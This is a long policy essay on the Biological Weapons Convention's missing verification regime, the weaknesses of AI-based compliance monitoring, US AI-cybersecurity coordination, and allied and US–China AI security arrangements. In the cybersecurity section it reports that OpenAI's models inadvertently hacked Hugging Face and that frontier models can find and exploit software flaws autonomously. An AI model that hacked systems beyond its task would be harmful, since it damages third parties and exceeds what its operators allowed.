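The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without any inspectors, and its members have been arguing about how to check compliance since the early 1990s. In September 2025 President Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance, but the plan is still vague. Whether or not the plan goes ahead, the convention is a useful precedent for an AI treaty, because governments agreed not to misuse a dual-use technology and left verification for later.

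### A ban based on purpose

Members may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned using them in war. The convention relies on a "general purpose criterion" rather than a list of forbidden organisms. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by Richard Guthrie from one of the convention's meetings, explains that this criterion prohibits everything relevant to the convention unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and amounts that fit that purpose. For example, a laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine, but keeping that microbe is illegal if the government means to use it as a weapon.

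This wording has stayed relevant because it covers organisms that nobody had discovered or designed in 1975, whereas a limit on training compute can be out of date within a few years. The drawback is that inspectors can't see a purpose in the way that they can count chips.

Comoros and Kiribati became the 188th and 189th parties in 2025, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The secretariat that serves all 189 parties has four employees, and funding for one of them runs out in 2027. Each party should send it an annual confidence-building return, which reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, biodefence research and unusual outbreaks. By a meeting in December 2025, the secretariat had received 117 returns for the year, which CBW Events (2025) describes as the sixth annual record in a row. The other 72 parties had sent nothing, and no one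 is responsible for checking whether the returns are true.

A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state or an ally may be able to veto an investigation. Russia complained to the Council in 2022 about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, but only China joined it in voting for an investigation, so none took place. A few visits by inspectors might have helped the United States by discrediting the accusation faster than its repeated denials did.

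### Why the verification protocol failed

The Soviet Union helped to launch the convention and then committed its worst violation by running the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the site but had no right to inspect it. A senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

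In 1994 the members set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol on verification. One draft (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997) would have required each country to declare its relevant activities to a new organisation within 60 days of the protocol's entry into force. The number was in square brackets, meaning that countries hadn't yet agreed on it. The next year the group was discussing voluntary visits to facilities (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1998). By 2001 the chair had a complete text that combined declarations, visits and investigations of suspected violations.

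That July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the protocol. The US government argued that it would not catch a determined cheat and would put national security and companies' confidential information at risk. Inspections can be both too weak and too intrusive, and Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off between transparency and security throughout arms control. It is especially severe in biology, because a visit long enough to establish what a drug company is making may also reveal how the company makes it.

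According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so it stopped once the United States said it could accept nothing the group produced. Several delegations had wanted to carry on. A protocol without the United States would have left out a very large share of the world's biotechnology industry, but it would have given the other members some experience of inspections, which they still lack.

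### The chemical contrast

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, does have inspectors. Members declare their stockpiles and relevant chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has several hundred staff. Its inspectors visit the declared sites, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, although none did in the convention's first 25 years.

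A militarily useful chemical arsenal usually takes tonnes of material, so the Chemical Weapons Convention can list chemicals and require plants to declare them above set amounts. Quantity is a much less useful measure for living organisms, because a small sample can multiply. Inspections haven't solved the problem of enforcement, as Russia's protection of Syria showed. But the chemical inspectorate at least established that Syria was breaking the rules, which the biological convention's four staff could not have done.

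Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls the biological convention "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

### What the United States has proposed

On September 23, 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He blamed the Covid pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas" and said many countries were continuing dangerous research. He spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. According to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a sceptical post on the disarmament blog The Trench, neither the White House nor the State Department published anything to explain the proposal.

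Fluegel reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". This was surprising because Russia often obstructs the convention's meetings and had spent years spreading the story about the laboratories in Ukraine. But there was no text for Russia to accept or reject, so its praise did not commit it to anything.

American officials gave more detail on December 15, at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The event was due to start with the question "What exactly is AI?", according to its flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could support the convention by helping countries fill in their confidence-building returns, flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains, helping to detect and investigate attacks, and improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The last paragraph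 of DiNanno's remarks covered verification but did not mention AI.

Speakers from the departments of War, Health and Energy followed, and mostly discussed general uses of AI such as drug development. Someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how to make sure the technology worked and how to keep countries' confidence in it. The Trench says the panel sidestepped the questions. CBW Events (2025) is slightly less critical, and takes DiNanno's presence as a sign of high-level interest. Officials that senior rarely come to these meetings, and The Trench recalls three earlier cases in 29 years.

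The United States submitted no working paper on the plan to the December negotiations. When the next session opened the following August, the only paper submitted was from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities. American diplomats have taken part in the verification talks, but mainly to narrow them. In February 2026 they wanted future discussions to cover only the convention's first two articles, which contain the basic ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. In August they questioned the words "legally-binding".

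The US government has been more active at home. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that fears of AI-enabled biological attacks have led the administration to revive biosecurity work it had cut. This may well reduce the danger to Americans, but it gives nobody a way to check what other governments are doing.

### Four years of talks about talks

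Trump made his proposal while the convention's members were already working on a slower effort to strengthen it. In 2022 they had created a working group to cover seven areas: international cooperation, science and technology, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help for countries that are attacked, and the convention's institutions and funding. The group had 60 days of meetings over four years. It also had to design two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to organise cooperation.

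The BWC Working Group was supposed to finish in 2025 but did not. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie follows the negotiations of August 17 to 21 day by day. Delegates highlight text in yellow when they agree on it informally and in green when they agree in a formal meeting. Green and yellow text together made up about 75 per cent of the draft in February and 93.5 per cent by the end of August. These figures may overstate how close the group is to success, because all the agreement is provisional. If members can't settle the last few paragraphs, they have no obligation to keep to the rest.

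Several of the remaining disputes have little to do with weapons. Some countries that import biotechnology want the right to challenge refused sales, while exporters want to keep the final say. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists these transfer controls among the deeply contested issues. The dispute stems from the treaty's bargain, which, like that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promises members access to peaceful technology. Iran and Russia have objected in several areas, but most other delegations broadly support the package.

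The members have agreed to set up another working group on verification, which would start after the review conference in 2027. In August they settled most of what the group may discuss, using a Dutch compromise that follows the structure of the convention's first article: prohibited activities, then organisms and toxins, then equipment and means of delivery.

This is real progress after two decades in which members barely discussed verification, but the timetable is slow. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), an early version that delegates have since revised heavily, would have the new group consider inspections, compulsory declarations, rapid investigations and perhaps a permanent organisation. The group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. Any measures it recommended would therefore come at least 57 years after the convention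 took effect, and each would again need consensus.

The current group's final session opened in Geneva on December 7, 2026, and is due to end on December 11. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the convention had no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that Guterres urged delegates to agree on the report that week. In August, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie suggests the old Geneva Protocol, which has no technology-sharing rules to dispute.

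### What AI could contribute

The most plausible uses of AI involve analysing information that countries already publish or that anyone can buy. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review calls this off-site analysis and describes it as one of the most immediate possibilities, because it doesn't require a country to let outside inspectors into its laboratories. The article argues that AI should support human judgement and never decide by itself whether a country is complying.

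The confidence-building returns are a good place to start. A program could translate all 117, compare each with the previous year's and flag changes, such as a laboratory that a country no longer mentions. It could also search scientific papers, company websites, patents and job advertisements for work that a country had left out of its return. Fluegel includes this kind of scanning among the possible uses. Four people could not read that much material, though they would still have to read whatever the program flagged.

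Trade records helped UN inspectors expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. In late 1994 and early 1995 they discovered that Iraq had imported far more laboratory supplies for growing bacteria than its hospitals needed. They kept rejecting Iraq's explanations until, in the summer of 1995, it admitted to having made biological weapons. An AI system could look for mismatches like this in every country's trade data at once. However, Iraq's imports could have had an innocent explanation, and ruling that out took inspectors with unusual powers, granted after Iraq lost a war.

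Satellite images are likely to help less with verifying the convention than with monitoring missile silos or large data centres. A new building or a higher fence is easy to see from space, but a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can look much the same. Biotechnology has low distinguishability, a term that Daley borrows for AI. Images are probably most useful for checking a specific claim, such as a country's statement that it has closed a site.

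Disease surveillance means checking hospital reports, laboratory results and sewage for signs of unusual outbreaks. It could detect an attack or an accident like the one in Sverdlovsk sooner, which would save lives even if nobody identified the cause. But it has serious weaknesses as a way to verify the convention, because it finds nothing until a pathogen has escaped or been released, and it can't easily distinguish a deliberate release from an accident or a natural outbreak. Scientists and intelligence agencies have studied the origin of Covid for years with far more data than most outbreaks produce, and they still disagree.

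All these methods would gather more information about open countries than secretive ones. Where scientists publish freely, companies file public accounts and newspapers report on outbreaks, a program has more to read and so more to flag. A system that treated the number of warnings as a measure of guilt would therefore be biased against the most open countries.

It is also unclear who would run the system. Fluegel suggests that the chance to export American AI could keep Trump interested in the convention. But China, Iran and Russia are unlikely to accept an American model's assessment of their laboratories, for the same reasons that the United States would reject a Chinese model's. A shared system would at least need published methods and data that every member could check. An official from the US Department of Energy pointed out at the Geneva event that somebody would also have to keep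 it reliable as the tools changed.

### A hundred false alarms

The Trench found no background papers for the American proposal, so there are no published error rates to judge it by.

Suppose the world has 10,000 facilities that could in principle make biological weapons, and five of them secretly do. An AI system detects 99 per cent of the covert facilities and raises a false alarm about only 1 per cent of the innocent ones. These numbers are invented, and the accuracy is generous. The system would produce:

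5 × 0.99 + 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 5 true alerts + 100 false alerts

Only about one alert in 21 would be real, even though the system is right 99 per cent of the time. Innocent facilities are so much more common that, even with a small error rate, their false alerts would far outnumber the real ones.

The result depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. With detection still at 99 per cent:

| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
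| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| 1% | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 1 | 83% |

Combining sources could greatly reduce false alerts. If a second system were just as accurate and made independent mistakes, running it on the 105 flagged facilities would leave five true alerts and one false one. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. An honest company that expands its vaccine plant will put up a new building, import equipment and advertise for microbiologists, so the satellite images, trade records and job advertisements could all look suspicious for the same innocent reason.

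Nobody could be sure of the 99 per cent detection rate either. Developers can measure false alarms by running the system on thousands of ordinary laboratories, but they know of very few secret weapons programmes on which to test detection. If tested on old data from five past programmes, a system that catches only 55 per cent of programmes would still have a one in 20 chance of detecting all five. Future programmes may also look different from the known ones, particularly if the people running them know what the system is designed to detect.

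The 2025 draft encourages members to try out verification measures with industry and report the results. A trial of an AI system would be more informative if the organisers published the number of false alarms as well as the successes, and if the people checking the alerts did not know which sites the organisers had planted as tests.

An alert is therefore a reason to inspect a facility. A government that imposed sanctions on the owners of all 105 listed facilities without inspecting them would be wrong about 100 of them. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, gives an example of what can happen without an inspection. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan because satellite images and a soil sample seemed to show that it was making weapons. Lewis says the suspicion was about biological weapons, though the public allegation at the time concerned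 an ingredient of nerve gas. In Lewis's account, the United States hit the wrong target despite having both kinds of evidence.

Inspectors could ask what a facility is for, which matters because the convention regulates purpose. They could compare the equipment with the products, read the records and interview the staff separately. They could also clear innocent facilities, whose governments would otherwise remain under suspicion. Without inspectors, any state that wanted to accuse a rival, as Russia did over Ukraine, could use a list of a hundred false alarms to support its claim.

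The calculation is quite encouraging for a treaty that already has inspectors, who could manage visits to 105 places but not to 10,000. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The UN Secretary-General can organise an investigation when someone appears to have used a biological weapon, but not when someone appears to be developing one. AI would therefore help the chemical and nuclear inspectorates most and the biological convention, for which Trump proposed it, least.

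### The sceptics and the optimists

Some specialists think no inspectorate could verify compliance with the convention. Fluegel reports that this view is becoming more common, because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon and an observer can't immediately tell which one it is making. Lewis says that earlier efforts even considered restrictions on breweries. The argument is convincing as a case that verification can't provide certainty, but verification can still be worth having, because a government that has to keep false records, coach its staff and worry about a surprise visit will find a secret programme more expensive and more likely to leak.

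Lewis is more concerned about politics. Lewis thinks an agreement on AI and biological weapons would need leaders who share a sense of danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and who agree that they must act. Neither condition holds now. China seems to believe it can manage the risks without slowing down, and might enter talks mainly to hold the United States back. Lewis also expects agreement to get harder with every additional participant and thinks the UN is the wrong place to begin.

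The biological convention's record supports the last point fairly well. Its 189 members decide by consensus, and they spent part of their final August session debating whether one paragraph should mention one article by number. But a small group would have a different problem in biology, because many countries have the necessary skills. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the world's AI chips but not most of its fermenters.

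In December 2025, Fluegel saw a diplomatic opportunity in Trump's call for binding verification at the General Assembly, since American officials had been vague and lukewarm about it for decades. Fluegel accepts that AI can't close the gap in the convention by itself, but thinks diplomats wasted time criticizing the technical idea when they could have used the political signal. The United States could, for example, supply poorer members with AI tools for medical research and for preparing their returns. This would give those countries some of the cooperation they have long asked for and give Trump a market for American technology.

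A year later the opportunity looks small, but it still exists. The United States has not blocked the plan for a new verification group, whereas in 2001 it ended the whole negotiation. But the members had already put verification back on the agenda in 2022, before Trump returned to office, so his speech did not cause its return. Fluegel's practical suggestions are good ones even if they don't lead to verification, because better returns from more countries would be an improvement on 117 unchecked ones.

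### What this suggests for an AI treaty

Governments could sign an AI treaty without verification much sooner than one with it. Schmidt's "no-surprise" treaty might begin that way, as a promise not to run secret tests. The argument for starting without verification is that a promise sets a standard, and checks can follow once countries trust each other a little more.

The Biological Weapons Convention offers some support for this. Guthrie points out that biological weapons never became widespread, although many people had feared they would, and gives the convention much of the credit. A country that wants them now has to hide this from nearly every other government and from any of its own scientists who might object.

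Yet governments had other reasons to give up biological weapons. They are unpredictable, and Lewis notes that they may infect the attacker. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, before there was a treaty, so the United States was promising to give up weapons it had already abandoned. The Soviet Union still broke its promise on an enormous scale. Armed forces and companies want advanced AI far more than armies ever wanted biological weapons, so a similar unverified promise about AI would be much more tempting to break.

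Any harm from cheating could also come faster. Outsiders took about two decades to learn the extent of the Soviet programme, and the world was lucky that nobody used what it produced. A secret AI training run could finish within a month or two.

Like biology, AI has both civilian and military uses, and its finished products are easy to copy. But AI is easier to verify in one respect, because inspectors can find and count the chips before the model exists. Negotiators would waste this advantage if they banned dangerous AI purely by its purpose, as the convention does with biology, and set no measurable limits. A purpose-based ban could still be useful alongside a compute threshold, since it would still apply after better algorithms made the threshold obsolete.

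The clearest lesson is that verification is hard to add later under a consensus rule, because any member that prefers the unverified treaty can block the change, as the United States did in 2001. The nuclear inspectorate found it easier to tighten its rules in 1997 because it already had inspectors and each country could accept the Additional Protocol separately. An AI treaty that began without verification could follow the nuclear example by setting up a small technical staff from the start, fixing a date for the first trial inspections, and letting members that want stricter checks adopt them without waiting for the rest.

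## Detecting cyber threats with AI: clearinghouses and an allied security organisation

AI has changed the search for software flaws faster than the search for secret weapons, partly because software is easier to check. A tester can often confirm a suspected flaw within hours by running the program and trying to trigger it. When an AI system flags a suspicious laboratory, someone usually has to visit it to find out whether the alert is right.

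### A skill that attackers and defenders share

By 2026 the best models could do much of this work alone. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a model, Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit flaws without human help. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned governments and businesses about attackers using such models. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

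In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies also warned that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Some of the signatories sell both the models and the defences, so they have more of a commercial interest in raising alarm than the intelligence agencies do.

Finding a software flaw first is equally useful to attackers and defenders. Defenders have some advantages, since they can search their own code before releasing it and fix what they find, but an attacker may need only one flaw that the defenders missed or haven't yet fixed. Searching for flaws can also cause harm when nobody intends an attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner.

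Developers can give defenders a head start by restricting who uses a model. In September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest hacking abilities at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). The head start lasts until someone else has a similar model. Defenders can also waste it, because AI has sped up finding flaws much more than getting thousands of organisations to install fixes.

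### Gold Eagle, the Treasury clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409, which also created the NSA's classified test of AI models, required the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. The White House announced the clearinghouse on July 14, twelve days after the deadline, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

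The Federal Register text gives the clearinghouse three jobs: coordinating software scanning, discovering and validating flaws, and coordinating and prioritising repairs. Suppose AI tools at ten banks find the same flaw in a free software library. Without coordination, the volunteers who maintain the library receive ten reports, probably mixed with reports of flaws that don't exist. The clearinghouse could merge the ten reports, confirm the flaw on a test copy, decide how urgent it is, and report it to the volunteers and the organisations most at risk.

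Some discoveries are harder to validate than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, compares two attacks that Anthropic published in July. One breaks a weakened version of HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, in a few hours, so anyone can check it by running the code. The other speeds up an attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher, and is much harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help, but according to the post, human experts often still have to confirm that the theorem it proves is the intended one.

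The order contains no method for ranking flaws. The usual considerations are how much damage a flaw could do, how many systems have it and whether anyone is already exploiting it. The developer normally writes the patch and users install it, so the clearinghouse mostly has to get the right information to both.

Nearly all of this is voluntary. The order does not require companies to report flaws, a choice Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the day after the order came out, according to FedScoop. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) says the clearinghouse can coordinate repairs but can't order a company to make them. The main exception is civilian federal systems, for which a separate part of the order tells CISA to issue binding directives. That part also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks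 and local utilities get security tools, since few of them have the staff to handle a large number of new warnings.

Companies have reasons not to report security flaws. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that telling Gold Eagle about a flaw could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. If thieves later used the flaw, the report would be evidence that the bank had known about it. The Treasury is an awkward recipient for these reports because one of its bureaus, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks. Congress could fix this by barring regulators and courts from using the reports against whoever sent them.

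The NSA's involvement is a particular problem for foreign companies. The Treasury had to consult the agency when forming the clearinghouse, and the order doesn't say whether the NSA may use a reported flaw against foreign networks before a patch is ready. A German software company, for example, would want to know this before reporting a flaw.

It is hard to tell how much the clearinghouse has done. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws, but gave no figures. SC Media noted that officials had not explained how they would protect sensitive data or how Gold Eagle would work with CISA's existing programmes. A month later, in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the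 government's promises were overblown, but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

A central list of unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to a spy, so protecting it is very important. Bracken (2026) reported in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that financial regulators had to defend their cyber practices to Congress on December 1 after a breach of a Treasury system. The breach isn't known to have involved Gold Eagle.

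### The PHP leak

In October 2026, three months after the launch, two critical flaws came to light in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The flaws let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. PHP's developers prepared fixes in private, as is normal, because announcing a flaw before the fix is ready mostly helps attackers.

Details of critical PHP vulnerabilities leaked a day before the planned announcement (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The developers released the patches on October 21. But the first known attempt to exploit the flaws was on October 17 (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*), so the leak can't have caused it. Either someone had found the flaws independently or word of them had already spread in private.

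Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches were released, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). A clearinghouse might have helped most at this point. If PHP's developers had reported the flaws to it, and Amazon had quickly recognised and reported the attempt, an analyst could have matched the two reports and urged the developers to release the patches early. That might have brought the release forward by two or three days.

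Attackers can study a patch to learn what it repairs, and Arghire reports mass activity soon after the release. Meanwhile, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed properly. Kerner (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell explained* that the flaws led to mass patching worldwide. The developers fixed four versions of PHP, but many servers run outdated versions, as Arghire points out, and those may have stayed open to attack for longer.

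Ranking soon proved useful. When a third flaw turned up, the PHP Foundation judged that it needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings and left the fix for a routine release (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). Operators who had just spent days on emergency work could deal with it later.

Telling a clearinghouse about a flaw also makes a leak more likely. Suppose that each organisation that knows about an unpatched flaw has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10 per cent with ten organisations and about 63 per cent with 100. Gold Eagle would do better to tell most of its members only that an urgent PHP update was coming on a certain day. They could find their PHP servers in advance without learning anything that would help an attacker.

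Foreign governments could benefit from the patches without an agreement with Washington, because PHP is free software and anyone in any country could download them.

### A weakness without a patch

The second case was much more secretive. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

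Here is who learned what, as far as public accounts show:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer onwards | AI companies describe their progress to US officials | The companies and parts of the US government |
| Some weeks before December | The NSA reportedly asks OpenAI and Anthropic to pause | The same |
| December 2 | The NSA tells operators of sensitive US networks to change their encryption "immediately"; eight technology companies support the advice | The public knows that AI companies found a problem |
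| December 3 | Britain confirms the discovery and says it heard of it through classified channels | The public knows that an ally had advance notice |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that their unreleased models were involved | The public knows who found the weaknesses, but not which systems have them |

According to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published, the weaknesses are in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but outsiders can't check this without the dates.

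A clearinghouse designed for software flaws could do little with such a report. PHP's developers could repair PHP, but no one can patch a mathematical weakness, so everyone using the weak method has to replace it. In this case, the replacement is post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The switch takes years, and some of the damage may already be done. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA notice warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later.

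Officials and companies gave confusing signals about how bad the problem was. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume the worst about anything that used RSA or elliptic curves, two very common cryptographic methods. But the Financial Times had sources who said the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version that protects most websites (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). An unrelated, theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards, which Anthropic had published on November 30, added to the confusion because everybody was about to be told to adopt those standards. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and a US official told people they "don't need to hoard food" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

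In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) argues that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. He also argues that NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, should speak for the government instead of the NSA. That seems right for public warnings because NIST, unlike the NSA, does not break codes, so people have less reason to suspect it of leaving something out.

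The request to pause is the most disputed part. The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had asked the two companies to stop their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. VandeHei separately reported a request from the administration and said it was unclear whether all the labs had complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed these accounts on December 8 and said it was not slowing AI. In their joint statement, the companies do not mention a pause, but they argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

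Some US officials feared that China could steal the work, which is a good reason to limit who can see it but a weaker reason to stop it. Two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other, so a Chinese laboratory with a similar model could probably find some too, without stealing anything. A pause would then mainly delay defenders in learning what they have to replace. A short pause could still be worthwhile if it gave operators time to start replacing vulnerable systems.

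Britain is the only foreign government whose role is reasonably clear. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms. He said questions about who had made it were "for NSA", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The NCSC kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, while Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems by the middle of 2027. The British may have good reasons for the slower schedule, and about 70 per cent of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. But a British hospital comparing the two dates can't tell whether the difference reflects reassuring information held by the NCSC or worrying information held by the companies.

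### The coalition proposed in 2024

In a January 2024 talk at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Eric Schmidt left open who would run AI-powered threat detection. Eleven months later, he helped write *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), published by the Hoover Institution. Its proposed answer is a "coalition security enterprise", in which the United States and its allies would study AI threats and prepare for them together. The enterprise would grow into an international organisation for AI security.

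The enterprise would have four missions: assess threats, create countermeasures, identify and fund the preparations society needs, and cope with uncertainty about where the technology is going. One class of threat is how the world's worst people and governments could misuse the most advanced models, and the other is losing control of a highly capable model. Zelikow and colleagues take no position on how soon human-level AI will arrive, but they want governments to have emergency options ready in case AI starts to improve itself rapidly.

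The most distinctive idea is that governments should do their own threat research as well as test companies' products. Testing a commercial model shows how someone might misuse it, but can miss the systems a hostile state might build with a different design or with data that no company has. The coalition's researchers would therefore explore such systems themselves, sometimes using classified intelligence, police information or data from government networks.

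Zelikow and colleagues compare this with vaccine research, in which scientists study and sometimes develop dangerous pathogens inside secure laboratories. The main danger, as with pathogens, is that a research team trying to anticipate the worst hacking system would probably have to build something close to it, which somebody could steal. A rival would also find it hard to tell defensive research from preparation for an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same difficulty because it bans work based on its purpose.

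A lead institution would work inside and outside the AI companies and protect their trade secrets. Zelikow and colleagues think democratic governments, not the institution, should decide how much risk is acceptable, and evaluators should inform that decision.

Membership would be arranged in three concentric circles. A small Coalition for AI Defense would be at the centre, and its members would have to be "ready, willing, and able", so friendship with Washington would not be enough. A larger circle would include a group of suppliers and the wider community of national AI testing institutes, and the largest would serve the rest of the world. An outsider's most likely way to join the coalition would be to contribute something it needs, such as chip-making equipment or a competent testing institute. A country with neither would probably continue only to receive advice.

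Governments have since done some of what the paper proposed, though not necessarily because of it. The NSA and Britain's AI Security Institute each assess some of these threats for their own governments. The Five Eyes warning in June was a simple joint threat assessment. Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, resembles the suppliers' group but sets no safety conditions. The allied security organisation remains a proposal, and Gold Eagle is an American body.

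The June export controls on Anthropic's models also damaged the trust a coalition would need. Before joining, allies would reasonably ask for a guarantee that the United States could not cut them off from the models they were supposed to study together.

### Leaving China out

An alliance can share secrets faster than a worldwide body because its members already trust one another with classified information. Britain, for example, had heard about the cryptographic weaknesses before the public knew where they came from. The 189 members of the Biological Weapons Convention could not have reached agreement that quickly. But the alliance would exclude China, the rival whose conduct matters most, so it could not inspect Chinese AI projects or secure commitments from China.

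The reply is that defence doesn't need China's consent, and China would have no veto over the coalition's work. Fixing a flaw in PHP protects a website from both Chinese spies and Russian criminals, even if no one knows who is attacking. Replacing weak encryption protects future messages even if China has already found the same weakness.

This argument is convincing for software flaws, mostly convincing for encryption, and much less convincing for the coalition's research into hostile AI systems. If Chinese intelligence discovered that several Western governments were secretly building the most dangerous hacking model they could, Beijing would probably not accept that the work was defensive, and might start or expand a similar project. The coalition could then be studying a threat it had helped to create. Zelikow and colleagues could reasonably answer that China is probably doing this research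 anyway, but no one outside China can be sure, and an organisation without Chinese members would have to rely on spies to find out.

The coalition still seems worth building for the defensive work, since the alternative in 2026 was for the NSA to decide what each ally learned and when. Joint teams of cryptographers could have checked the December discovery and given hospitals in both countries the same deadline. They would also have had to decide whether to warn Beijing. Chinese banks and power companies use much of the same software as Western ones, and a criminal who broke into a Chinese bank could cause a crisis well beyond China. An alliance has no natural way to send that warning, so the United States would need a separate channel to China.

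## The US–China warning channel for AI incidents

At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Each government's written account of the summit describes the channel in one sentence. Most of the details come from remarks by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and China has not publicly confirmed all of them.

### From New York to Shenzhen

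In Beijing in May, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* describes this as an agreement to launch one, but Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two governments did not formalise it then.

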